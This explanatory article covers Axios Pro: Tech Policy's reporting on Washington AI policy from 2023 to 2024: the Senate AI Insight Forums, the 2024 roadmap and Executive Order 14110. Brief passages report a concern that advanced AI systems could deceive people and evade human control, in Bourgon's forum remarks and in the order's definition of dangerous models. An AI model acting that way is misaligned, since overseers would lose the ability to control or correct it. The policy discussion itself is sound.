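# Axios Pro: Tech Policy and its coverage of AI policy in Washington, 2022 to 2024

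## What the newsletter was and how it worked

Axios Pro: Tech Policy was a paid email newsletter about U.S. federal technology policy that the news company Axios published from March 27, 2023 to August 28, 2025. Ashley Gold and Maria Curi reported and wrote it, and Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather edited it. Its intended readers were people who work on tech policy for a living, such as lobbyists, company lawyers, advocates and congressional staff. During this period, Congress and the White House made their first serious attempts to write rules for artificial intelligence, and AI became much of what the newsletter covered.

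Axios launched in 2017. Its founders came from the political news outlet Politico and built the company on newsletters written in a style they call "smart brevity", which uses short paragraphs, bullet points and labels. Curi joined from Bloomberg Law, where she had covered cybersecurity and telecommunications since 2021, according to Talking Biz News. Before that she reported for Inside U.S. Trade, another subscription service for specialists.

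### Launch and price

Axios planned the newsletter in 2022 but published no regular issue until 2023. In September 2022, Roush reported in *Axios plans policy newsletters for tech, health care and energy* that Axios meant to start all three by the end of the year. By autumn, the company had set the health policy launch for November 14 and postponed the other two until 2023, according to AdExchanger's *Axios Is Building Toward An Even Revenue Split Between Ads And Subscriptions*. Early in 2023, it was aiming to launch the tech newsletter in February, but it missed that date. In a preview issue on March 15, Axios (2023) announced a March 27 launch, and the first regular issue went out as scheduled.

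The newsletter was part of Axios Pro, Axios's paid subscription business, which opened in January 2022 with newsletters on mergers and acquisitions. *Axios launches $599-a-year Pro newsletters* (Turvill and Kersley, 2022) described them as a product for bankers, investors and senior executives. A year later, one Pro newsletter cost $599 a year and the full set cost $2,499, according to Digiday's *Axios Pro generated $2 million in 2022*. More than 3,000 people or firms subscribed in 2022, bringing in about $2 million, or roughly 2% of Axios's revenue. Axios's long-term goal was to get half its revenue from subscriptions. When asked whether Pro made a profit, a spokesperson called it an investment, which Digiday's editors took to mean that it did not.

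All these figures predate the tech newsletter. Axios does not appear to have published a price or a subscriber count for Tech Policy alone, so $599 is only a reasonable guess at what one reader paid. Companies that bought for several employees paid less per person.

The obvious competitor was Politico Pro, which dates from 2011 and costs far more. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Online Posts Misrepresent Government Subscriptions to News Services* (2025) used two federal contracts to calculate prices of about $2,900 and $3,200 per person per year. Politico's parent company put the number of subscribers at about 5,000, some 6% of them in government. Dyos (2025), in *News outlet Politico got dragged into the USAID chaos*, reported that some deals reach five figures. Politico Pro supplies bill trackers, directories of officials, custom alerts and the work of more than 500 policy reporters, while Axios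 was selling emails from two reporters. Axios's publisher, Nick Johnston, had presented the difference as an advantage when the deals newsletters began. He told InPublishing's *Axios launches subscription product Axios Pro* that nobody puts Politico Pro on a personal credit card, but a reader might do that for Axios.

Axios also had to compete with free work. The website Tech Policy Press, which asks for donations, publishes a monthly review of federal and state action, most recently *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A monthly review serves readers who want to catch up on past events, but someone who pays $599 mostly wants to hear about upcoming action early enough to call a Senate office about it.

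### What its readers were following

A federal law starts as a bill that a member of the House or Senate introduces. A committee may hold hearings on the bill and then a markup, a session where members amend the text and vote on it. A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so one party can rarely pass anything alone. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, which is why Senator Ted Cruz tried in 2025 to attach a ban on state AI laws to one.

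Most bills never become law, and any still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapse. Axios (2025) described a typical case in its July 31, 2025 issue. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would bar deceptive AI-made depictions of federal candidates, got out of committee in 2024 but never reached the floor. Its sponsors had to reintroduce it in April 2025 and wait for another markup.

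An executive order is quicker and weaker than a statute. The president signs it without a vote, and it directs federal agencies to use powers and money that Congress has already given them. The next president can revoke it, as President Trump did with President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, while a statute stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. That December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Axios (2025) reported that he could tell the attorney general to sue states and the commerce secretary to attach conditions to grants, but he needed Congress to set a national standard, so the order called for a proposal to Congress.

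### The launch issue

The issue of March 27, 2023 is a good example of the format. Axios (2023) opened it with a lead story on online content under the company's standard heading, "1 big thing". Gold argued that Congress had lost interest in breaking up large technology companies and had turned to what appears on their platforms: moderation, transparency, children's safety and alleged political bias.

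Fixed labels divide the story into sections. Gold's judgment that companies were back on the defensive about their content rules appears under "Why it matters", and the evidence, a count of the year's hearings so far, appears under "Driving the news". Quotations come under "What they're saying", background under "The big picture" and "Flashback", and forecasts under "What to watch". A reader with one minute can read only the first and last sections. The labels also make it fairly easy, years later, to separate what the reporters knew from what they or their sources expected.

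Gold had asked lawmakers who led the relevant committees for their priorities, and printed answers from Senators Richard Blumenthal, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers. All four included children's safety. Hickenlooper and McMorris Rodgers named it outright, and Blumenthal and Blackburn wanted to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. Most of the answers came from aides and spokespeople. They are good evidence of what each office wanted to be known for, but little evidence of what any of the four lawmakers would give up to pass a bill.

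The other people quoted came from the newsletter's target market. Bruce Mehlman, a lobbyist, said platforms were becoming more open about how their systems work. Gold named Mehlman's firm without saying that it lobbies or for whom, which outsiders, unlike Washington subscribers, would not know. Gold did identify Nu Wexler, a consultant, as a veteran of several big technology companies, and gave a separate item to Wexler's remark that large companies would discuss anything "other than competition". An unnamed industry insider mocked Congress's habit of answering every online scandal with a hearing.

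Four months after ChatGPT's release, the lead story mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, only twice and in passing, once in a list of worries about technology and once as a likely subject for future hearings. The story ended with a forecast from Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, that children's issues had the best chance of progress because the parties could agree on them. In July 2025, the Kids Online Safety Act was still on Gold and Curi's list of bills to watch. It had been reintroduced in a new Congress and was awaiting action by the Senate Commerce Committee.

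### Where the information came from

Much of the newsletter's value came from material that other people did not have yet. The preview issue included a leaked memo by Republican staff for a Senate antitrust hearing. According to the memo, Democrats could not support a bill against the big platforms unless it left the platforms free to "censor speech". The memo is solid evidence of how the staff framed the matter, but poor evidence about the Democrats. The staff also claimed that several Republican senators had declined to rejoin an antitrust bill. Gold checked this with all six of the bill's former Republican backers. One office restated its support and the others declined to comment, so the claim stayed unconfirmed. Gold and Curi later worked from a leaked draft of Executive Order 14110, which carried the added risk that the text could change before the president signed it.

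Remarks that a company shares in advance are weaker evidence. On the morning of the first AI Insight Forum, a closed Senate meeting in September 2023, a source close to the chipmaker Nvidia told Gold and Curi that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, would say senators should look at existing laws before passing new ones. That shows what message Nvidia wanted to circulate that day. To learn whether Huang delivered it and how the senators received it, the reporters needed someone who had been in the room, and those people often talked only if they weren't named.

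Anonymity made some sources hard for readers to judge. In the preview, an unnamed Republican lobbyist told Gold that the Open App Markets Act, a bill aimed at Apple's and Google's app stores, had "good momentum". The bill did not pass. When senators reintroduced it in June 2025, Gold and Curi wrote that they did not expect much movement. The lobbyist may have been mistaken, or may have had a client who wanted the bill to seem likely to pass. Readers could not tell which, because they did not know who the client was. In the same story, Representative Ken Buck, a Republican with something to lose by speaking publicly, correctly predicted under his own name that antitrust bills would face a harder path, and said that his party's leader had not been talking about them.

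Some exclusives came from organisations looking for coverage. Amdocs, which supplies software to telecoms companies, gave Curi a survey of 1,000 consumers. Nearly half held the federal government responsible for fair internet access, and 18% held companies responsible. Curi published the method and margin of error and told readers that the results suited the industry Amdocs serves.

Subscribers could also meet politicians. Senator Ed Markey was the featured guest at the launch party, a happy hour at a Capitol Hill bar. Such events may help reporters get their calls returned, but they don't produce evidence that readers can check.

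### The argument over access

Reporting of this kind is useful because much of federal policy takes shape without a public record, and a draft or guest list that gets out early gives outsiders time to object. Gold and Curi's story on the first forum, for example, included complaints about the closed doors and the number of technology executives invited alongside the companies' previews. One of the complaints was a letter from more than 70 artists who use generative AI.

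One objection to reporting based on leaks is that sources decide what to hand over, when and to whom, so a reporter who needs more leaks has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A paid policy newsletter has a further problem because its sources and subscribers are largely the same people. A lobbyist who praises a bill in the newsletter is also lobbying the Senate aides and other lobbyists who read it.

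Axios's wider business gives some grounds for the worry. In an interview recorded in September 2025 with Morrissey, who hosts the media podcast *The Rebooting Show*, Axios's revenue chief Jacqueline Cameron described the company's core market as "business to influence". Morrissey said more bluntly that the advertising came from companies trying to influence regulators and lawmakers. Cameron added that Axios runs no opinion pieces, which keeps it acceptable to both parties and comfortable for advertisers. None of this is evidence that an advertiser or a source distorted a story by Gold or Curi, who could be critical of the industry. In their last issue, they called the delay of Colorado's AI law a clear example of tech lobbying power. The objection seems stronger against forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome than against stories in which the reporters quoted a document they had.

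### Out from behind the paywall

Some of Pro's paid reporting had always reached the public. When Pro began in 2022, its senior editor, George Moriarty, told Turvill and Kersley that some scoops would go in front of the paywall. For AI policy, the main outlet was Axios AI+, a free newsletter about the technology. On September 13, 2023, Axios (2023) led AI+ with Gold and Curi's forum story and credited them as Axios Pro reporters, so anyone could read the leaked schedule and Nvidia's talking points on the morning of the meeting. Subscribers paid to get more of this reporting, and perhaps to get it sooner.

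Axios ended the paid version abruptly. The July 31, 2025 issue set out a schedule for August and gave no hint of a closure. Four days later, Axios emailed subscribers that it was bringing its policy coverage "out from behind the Pro paywall" to strengthen its free newsletters. In *Axios’ Quiet Retreat*, an article for the media newsletter Status, Darcy (2025) interpreted the email as a retreat and a stumble in the company's effort to make money from insider information. The two accounts are compatible, since Axios did move the coverage to free newsletters, but publishers don't usually give away a product that is selling well, and Axios released no subscriber numbers to contradict Darcy's reading.

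In the final issue, on August 28, Axios (2025) told readers whom to ask about partial refunds. Axios (2025) closed its energy policy newsletter the same day with nearly the same notice. On September 12, Gold and Curi (2025) introduced *Axios AI+ Government*, a free Friday newsletter on how governments regulate and use AI. They kept their editors and methods. The first issue, for example, had exclusive interviews with the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and with Jack Clark, head of policy at the AI company Anthropic. They widened the beat to the states and other countries. Both were still writing the newsletter in 2026, according to the Axios staff pages *Ashley Gold* and *Maria Curi*.

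At least three of the old paid issues (the launch issue, the July 31 issue and the final one) can now be read in full on Axios's website without a subscription, as can the March 2023 preview.

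## Reporting on the Senate's closed AI forums

Axios reported on the Senate's plans for AI months before the forums began. Its April 13, 2023 story, *Scoop*, revealed that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had been circulating a framework for AI regulation among outside experts. The story ran on the free site, so subscribers to the new newsletter had no advantage. It relied on one unnamed source with knowledge of the proposal.

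The framework had four "guardrails". Developers would have to identify who trained an algorithm and for what audience, disclose where its data came from, and explain how the algorithm arrives at its responses. The fourth, "transparent and strong ethical boundaries", is vague.

In June, Schumer announced a broader set of objectives called the SAFE Innovation Framework. He argued that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI and promised a series of expert meetings, the AI Insight Forums (Miller, 2023). Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* is a running record of the forums on the free website Tech Policy Press.

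### How the forums worked

Schumer ran the forums with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. The four later published their conclusions as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They held nine sessions on six days:

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
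| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as health care and finance | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

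The hosts invited executives, academics, union leaders and advocates to speak, and moderated the discussion themselves. Any senator could attend, but the press and public could not. More than 65 senators came to the first forum, where the rules barred them from asking questions. By contrast, Schumer told Axios he had promised the AI critics among the guests ample time for questions.

Senators' interest faded quickly. Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators besides the hosts to attend any of the eighth forum. The later sessions were also short for the number of speakers. The fourth gave 16 people two hours, or about seven minutes each, and some of them told Miller they had felt rushed.

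Schumer's office eventually put most speakers' written statements online, though none from the first forum. To learn what people said aloud, outsiders depended on attendees who were willing to talk to reporters.

### What the newsletter added

Schumer gave Axios an interview on the day of the first forum. He said the next session would cover how government could encourage innovation while limiting its risks, and that smaller companies would get invitations. He wanted AI legislation to be modelled on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing. Both parties would be involved from the start, and committees would draw on technical information from the forums. He expected companies to dislike some of the details.

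This told subscribers what Schumer intended, but he was describing a meeting he had hosted and had an obvious interest in calling it a success. Some of his optimism soon became outdated. He said Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, was interested in getting something done on AI, but the House removed McCarthy as Speaker three weeks later.

Miller credited Axios with being the first to report some of the speakers at the second forum. Curi published the complete speaker lists for the two November 1 sessions a day ahead. They named 31 people (Axios, 2023), 29 of whom appear in the list that the working group published in May 2024. The other two were union representatives. The Communications Workers of America, for instance, sent its president instead of the official Curi had named.

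Curi also found out what several speakers planned to argue. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted employers to cut hours before cutting jobs, with a targeted job guarantee and unemployment insurance as a safety net. Rob Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, expected AI to have no major effect on employment. He said policy should support AI that replaces workers as well as AI that assists them, because the economy needs the productivity. A lobbyist for an employer or a union could prepare for that disagreement before the session.

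The preview was weaker on the discussion itself. Curi listed Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, among the company speakers without comment. Several attendees told Miller that Ton-That got a notable share of the time, and that a labour leader objected to the use of facial recognition to monitor workers and identify protesters. Curi also wrote that President Biden's new executive order on AI was "turbocharging" legislative efforts, but Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, told Miller that the order had not affected the discussion at all.

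### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

The eighth forum was the Senate's only session on whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. Its full title was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to a 2023 blog post by Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI more intelligent than people.

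In its preview, Axios set out the case against the session's premise under the heading "Reality check". It wrote that a common thread in the newsletter's reporting was that doomsday scenarios distracted from more common or short-term risks, or were a fear tactic meant to entrench the bigger companies. Axios did not say who held this view or how many people its reporters had heard it from.

Axios next quoted Hodan Omaar, an ITIF policy analyst, who said there were enough believers in imminent "God-like AI" that policymakers felt compelled to act. She urged them not to let "dogmatic narratives" drown out good-faith work on possible risks. Axios then quoted Bourgon's written remarks, which he had shared in advance, under the heading "The other side". He expected developers to soon build systems that would outperform people at most tasks. He argued that because advanced AI systems are "akin to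 black boxes", building smarter-than-human ones without a better technical understanding would end in people losing control of them.

Omaar and Bourgon got about the same amount of space, and Bourgon's position came from his own text. The headings were less fair, because "Reality check" presented one side's opinion as a correction of the other's. The preview's list of featured speakers also left out Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Both had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Leaving them out made worry about catastrophe seem more confined to one small institute than it was.

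On the morning of December 6, Schumer began by asking the 17 speakers for their p(doom), the probability they assigned to advanced AI being disastrous for humanity. The question does not appear in his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), and became public only because people in the room talked about it. Axios's *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* reported it that day. One participant, who asked not to be named, called the moment "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number.

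Miller's account, published two days later, names the speakers and gives their reasons. Schumer had also asked for each speaker's "p(hope)", and allowed 30 seconds or less for both answers. Bourgon put the risk in the double digits but saw little use in being more exact. He said the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%) would all be unacceptably high. Russell rejected the question, arguing that people will decide how AI turns out and are not merely forecasting it like the weather. Omaar put the risk in roughly the same range as other hypothetical dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

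These answers seem to fit the description "all over the place", but that summary left out a lot. Bourgon and Omaar disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Russell objected that a probability is the wrong thing to ask for when the outcome depends on what governments and companies choose to do. Subscribers who read only the newsletter missed both arguments, which a senator deciding whether to regulate would need to hear.

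Miller's reporting also bears on the "fear tactic" charge. Attendees said others in the room quickly rejected the theory that alarm about AI was a way for big companies to capture regulation. Russell made the opposite accusation, that the people who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI. Neither claim about motives settles whether the danger is real, and Russell's is one participant's recollection of a closed meeting. Still, the newsletter had printed the first accusation and did not print the second.

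Schumer's remarks were more balanced than the coverage. In his opening he asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms", divided the session into an hour on risks and an hour on solutions, and said that most uses of AI were not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power. Yet in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) he called for enforceable guardrails against both short-term and long-term risks. He also said that progress on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was key to reducing existential risk, and that the federal government should help achieve it quickly.

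The newsletter's story contained none of this. It did report Schumer's comment that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. The forum seems to have given both sides a reasonable hearing, although some attendees wanted more time on solutions. The newsletter accurately quoted those who feared catastrophe before the forum but largely dropped them afterward, and the most memorable detail in its coverage of the day made the subject sound eccentric. A short same-day story about two forums could not include everything, but Schumer's position on alignment research mattered more to policy than his refusal to name a number.

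### The December review

On December 19, 2023, Axios reviewed the whole series and concluded that readers were "not that much closer" to knowing how Congress would handle AI than six months earlier. Most of the participants and lobbyists it consulted found the forums helpful, saying they had built momentum for legislation and brought together people who would not normally meet. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy credited the senators for the dialogue but questioned how much legislative text committees could produce in a shortened election-year calendar. Anna Puglisi, a Georgetown researcher who spoke at the ninth forum, could not tell from the lawmakers' questions what they ultimately wanted to do.

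Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, had attended the first forum and was harsher. She said the effort had not "come to much more than conversation" and compared it unfavourably with progress in the European Union. She said disagreement among the major companies had paralysed Congress. She also objected that so few people held so much power and that communities of color were still unlikely to be present when decisions were made. Her criticism fits the evidence better than the praise does, since the people who said the forums had built momentum could not point to a result.

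The reporters then listed six tensions to watch:

- Many speakers wanted easier immigration for AI specialists, a subject on which Congress rarely agrees.
- Agencies needed money even for the AI work they already had.
- Committees would fight over jurisdiction.
- Developers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, felt that larger companies with closed models were boxing them out.
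- "Doomsayers" and "realists" were competing for regulators' attention.
- Lawmakers would have to show that they were not serving the loudest and richest companies.

The list is good, except for the label "realists", which favours one side of the argument. The review's list of the forums' subjects also contains an error. It matches the plan Schumer announced in June rather than the sessions he held, so it omits elections and democracy, which had its own forum and which Schumer repeatedly called urgent.

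### Waiting for the report

The December preview told subscribers to expect more forums in 2024, probably with a different format, but none followed. After the ninth session, the four senators handed the work to the committees and began writing a report.

The newsletter was more accurate about the report's timing. In the February 29 issue, Axios (2024) expected the report in March, which Rounds had told Gold was the earliest it would come out. By the April 9 issue, Axios (2024) had changed the forecast to May, which proved correct. Gold and Curi had learned that the text was finished or nearly finished, and that the Senate's crowded calendar was delaying its release.

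They had also learned that some other senators resented the closed doors and the ban on questions, and that committee staff had expected to see more of the draft. One unnamed source accused the four hosts of "bogarting of territory", or hogging work that belonged to the committees. Committee staff have a reason to defend their committee's jurisdiction, but the ban on questions was real, and the complaint matched the jurisdictional fight the newsletter had predicted in December. Gold and Curi argued that AI was more likely than semiconductors to divide senators because it touches so many parts of life, which was a sensible correction to the comparison Schumer had offered them in September.

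Schumer said on May 8 that the report would come out "within a few weeks", as Axios (2024) noted the next day. He and his colleagues released it on May 15.

### The roadmap and its critics

The 31-page roadmap mostly lists subjects for committees to consider. Its firmest request is for Congress to raise spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that had proposed $8 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. Schumer said defence might need a similar amount on top, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*.

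The wording on regulation is much softer. The three disclosure rules in the April 2023 scoop had become suggestions that committees consider transparency requirements, evaluate whether developers should reveal their training data, and explore whether systems must be explainable. For dangerous AI, the senators favoured rules based on what a system can do, and asked committees to work out when developers should have to submit models for testing before release. They also asked committees to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence is, and how large its risks would be. The term usually means AI as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Schumer had asked 17 experts much the same question in December, with half a minute each to answer.

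The senators' plan followed the example of the CHIPS and Science Act only in part. They again wanted emergency appropriations, the method Schumer had used for semiconductors (Ambrose, 2024), but Schumer had given up on a single large law. Axios's *Election related AI bills advance out of Senate Rules* (2024) reported that he preferred to move individual bills as they gained support, and Young, speaking to The Washington Times (2024), played down the chances of an overarching law. In March 2026, almost two years later, Gold and Curi wrote that Washington had renewed momentum for federal AI laws but "no roadmap on how to get there".

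Rounds's forecast is harder to judge. In December he told reporters that the group was eyeing "five or six" bills, but declined to name them so that committees could feel the work was theirs. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Senate unveils long anticipated AI roadmap* (2024), counted five bills that the roadmap endorsed. The roadmap itself cites six by number, though the senators supported only one section of one of them. Either count matches his forecast, but senators introduced two of the six in spring 2024, so Rounds can't have been describing exactly this list.

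Industry groups liked the roadmap. Makaryan (2024) reports in *Policy Highlights, Week of May 13, 2024* that BSA, a software trade association, praised its emphasis on innovation. Omaar, whom Axios Pro: Tech Policy had quoted before the eighth forum, said it would help set the country on the right course, according to the same report.

Most advocates did not. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had spoken at the first forum, told Roll Call that the document was "scant on details" about preventing harm and focused almost solely on investment that would bolster large technology companies. In February, Senator Cory Booker had told Curi he was confident that the framework would reflect discussions of equity and civil rights. The senators wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination law, but on unequal effects they did little more than acknowledge that "some have concerns". Rumman Chowdhury,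 who also spoke at the first forum, had expected no better from a bipartisan guidance document in an election year.

People worried about catastrophe were also disappointed. The Center for AI Policy complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that the roadmap had "no destination". The senators referred to doomsday scenarios in their introduction and to existential risks in their summary of the eighth forum, so Roll Call went too far in reporting that they made no mention of extinction risks. The newsletter's division between doomsayers and realists had become a poor guide to the politics, because groups on both sides wanted binding rules, which the senators had not proposed.

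### The newsletter's coverage that week

Gold reported in *Sen. Amy Klobuchar wants to ban deceptive AI in elections* that Klobuchar, who was not waiting for the roadmap, would put three bills on AI and elections to a committee vote on Wednesday, May 15. Klobuchar's office reprinted the column. The roadmap came out a few hours before the vote, and all three bills passed the committee, the first major AI bills to do so that year.

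Axios's report on the vote described the roadmap as a "sweeping report detailing how Congress should move on AI", with election bills a top priority. The roadmap is broad, but it is less detailed than that description suggests and mostly lists things for committees to consider. Its page on elections names none of Klobuchar's three bills, but Schumer strongly endorsed all of them in a floor speech that day, according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo.

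The following Monday, Axios (2024) covered who would try to influence the bills. The lead item reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were visiting Congress more often. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said the roadmap's biggest disappointment was its lack of attention to open-source AI. The second item was an exclusive on a "shadow report" by public interest groups, including AI Now and Accountable Tech. They said the roadmap committed public money to innovation without explaining how it would help or protect people, and they demanded enforceable laws on issues such as labour, privacy and racial justice. The issue included no one speaking for people whose main fear was catastrophe.

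The spending plan depended on Schumer's control of the Senate, which Democrats lost in the November 2024 election. A week later, Roll Call's *Schumer’s AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) reported that parts of the roadmap might survive into the new Congress, but it would be hard to win support for the billions in extra spending. The experts it consulted expected any resulting legislation to favour industry and play down civil rights.

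## Tracking Executive Order 14110 through the agencies

On Friday, October 27, 2023, three days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the newsletter published details from a leaked draft. Axios's *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* drew on a version dated October 23 that was more than 100 pages long.

The article began with discrimination. The labor secretary would have to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination when they hire with AI, and the housing secretary would have to do the same for tenant screening systems. The draft also encouraged two financial regulators to look for bias in underwriting. The article then covered immigration, including easier routes for AI experts and a possible overhaul of the H-1B visa for skilled workers. The emphasis on discrimination made some sense, because dozens of organisations had been pressing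 the White House on civil rights and wanted to know whether any of their demands had been met.

The rules for AI developers mattered at least as much to the newsletter's readers, but the article's only sentence about computing power came near the end and was misleading. It said models needing more than a certain amount of computing power "would be considered malicious" until the commerce secretary had evaluated the technical conditions.

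The closest passage in the signed order is section 4.2(c), reproduced in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. It required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud companies report any foreign customer training a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce was to define such models, and until it did, any model above a computing threshold would count. The provision was based on what someone might do with a model, and its only consequence was a report about the customer, which did not imply that the customer intended misuse.

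The October 23 draft may have differed from the signed text, and Axios quoted little of it. But the "until" clause in the article matches the signed text so closely that it seems more likely Axios cut too much when paraphrasing.

By Monday the reporters had a much better account. In *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data*, Curi and Gold (2023) explained that the threshold would trigger reporting for future models and not restrict existing ones. They relied on a White House fact sheet and a senior official, who also said the administration had not warned the industry about how it would enforce the reporting duty. They wrote that companies would have to share safety test results before releasing a model, but the signed order required reports "on an ongoing basis" and did not tie them to release.

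### What the order required

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. They had to describe their training plans and security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find dangerous flaws. Most of the rest of the order directed federal agencies to write guidance, study risks, propose rules and hire specialists, often within a set number of days. Researchers at Stanford counted 150 requirements.

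Section 4.2 set these interim thresholds, which Commerce could later change:

| Who would report | What triggered a report |
|---|---|
| Developers | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences |
| Owners of computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits a second, that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second |
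| Cloud companies with foreign customers | A model needing more than 10²⁶ operations and trained on a cluster of that kind |

A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. Neither of the October articles mentioned this part of the definition. Malo Bourgon described a similar danger to senators at the eighth forum, five weeks after the order.

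### Following the deadlines

Around each of the order's major deadlines, Gold and Curi reported which tasks the White House considered finished, highlighted the ones that mattered to their readers, and listed what was coming next.

The first large batch of tasks was due 90 days after signing. Axios's *Meeting the AI executive order deadlines* (2024), in the January 29 issue, relayed the White House's announcement that agencies had completed them all. Commerce had begun using the Defense Production Act and had proposed the cloud rule. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data they could not otherwise afford. The issue also referred to "hundreds of deadlines", more than the order contained.

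The newsletter devoted its entire first anniversary issue, on March 27, to the order. In Axios's *AI EO poised to hit on Hill priorities* (2024), Curi sorted the coming tasks by issues Congress was already debating: jobs, discrimination, copyright and research. A lobbyist for musicians, for example, could learn that the Patent and Trademark Office had to send the president recommendations on copyright. Gold listed the dates for changes inside government, ending with an October report on AI in criminal justice. All of this was in the public text of the order, but few people wanted to read the whole text and track the dates themselves.

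Curi wrote that the order "instructs" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to examine how lending and housing laws apply to AI. That was too strong, because the order's definition of an agency excludes independent regulators such as the bureau, so Biden could only encourage it to act. The October article had quoted the weaker wording from the draft.

For the order's six-month mark on April 29, Axios interviewed Ben Buchanan, a White House official working on AI. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI professionals, and Buchanan said applications had "flooded" in from people willing to accept lower pay. He also admitted that existing staff were doing the order's work on top of their old jobs: "We didn't take things off their plate." That admission was more useful to readers than another list of completed tasks, because they could see where delays might come from.

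On July 26, Axios reported that agencies had met that day's deadlines too. The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, had published draft guidelines to help developers prevent misuse of their models. More than 80 research teams had received resources through the NSF pilot. The White House said the number had reached over 150 teams in 34 states by the order's first anniversary. The CREATE AI Act, a bill then before Congress, would have made the program permanent.

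### Chief AI officers

The order required the White House Office of Management and Budget to write rules for how agencies use AI. The office released them on March 28, 2024, the date Axios Pro: Tech Policy had given its readers. Each agency had 60 days, until May 27, to name a chief AI officer, and the largest agencies also had to set up governance boards by then.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), agencies had until December 1 to put safeguards on any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency using AI to detect benefit fraud, for instance, would need a person to oversee important decisions and a way for anyone harmed to seek a remedy. An agency that could not apply the safeguards had to stop using the system unless its leaders justified an exception.

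Two days after the May deadline, Axios's *Agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024) reported that 24 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer. Gold and Curi then interviewed some of the appointees. Dorothy Aronson of the NSF said the hardest part of the job was finding people with the right skills in data, privacy, law and technology. Eric Hysen, who was already chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security, was spending more than half his time on AI. He worried that if the department used AI in ways that alarmed people, it could lose the public's permission to use it at all.

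In the same issue, Jules Polonetsky, one of the technology industry's early chief privacy officers, told Curi that such posts could be just for show unless the people in them had staff, tools and authority.

Later research partly supports his worry. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the websites of 266 agencies for evidence of a chief AI officer, using information available in October 2024. All 24 of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had named one, which fits the newsletter's count, but only 80 of the 266 had done so publicly. Some others may have appointed an officer without announcing it, but the newsletter's opening line, that agencies "across the federal government" now had one, went further than the evidence.

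Of the officers Wang and colleagues could identify, 89% already held another significant post, as Hysen did, and only one came from outside government. About 65% of agencies did not specifically ask Congress for AI money in their 2025 budget requests. The Defense Department asked for $435 million. The other agencies that asked sought an average of $270,000 to run the officer's operation, enough to pay for very few specialists.

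Still, the agencies complied more often than they had under earlier orders. Of 35 large agencies, 30 published a plan for following the budget office's rules or a statement that they did not use AI. Only 5 of 40 had published the plans required by a 2019 order from Trump's first term.

### Checking the White House's claims

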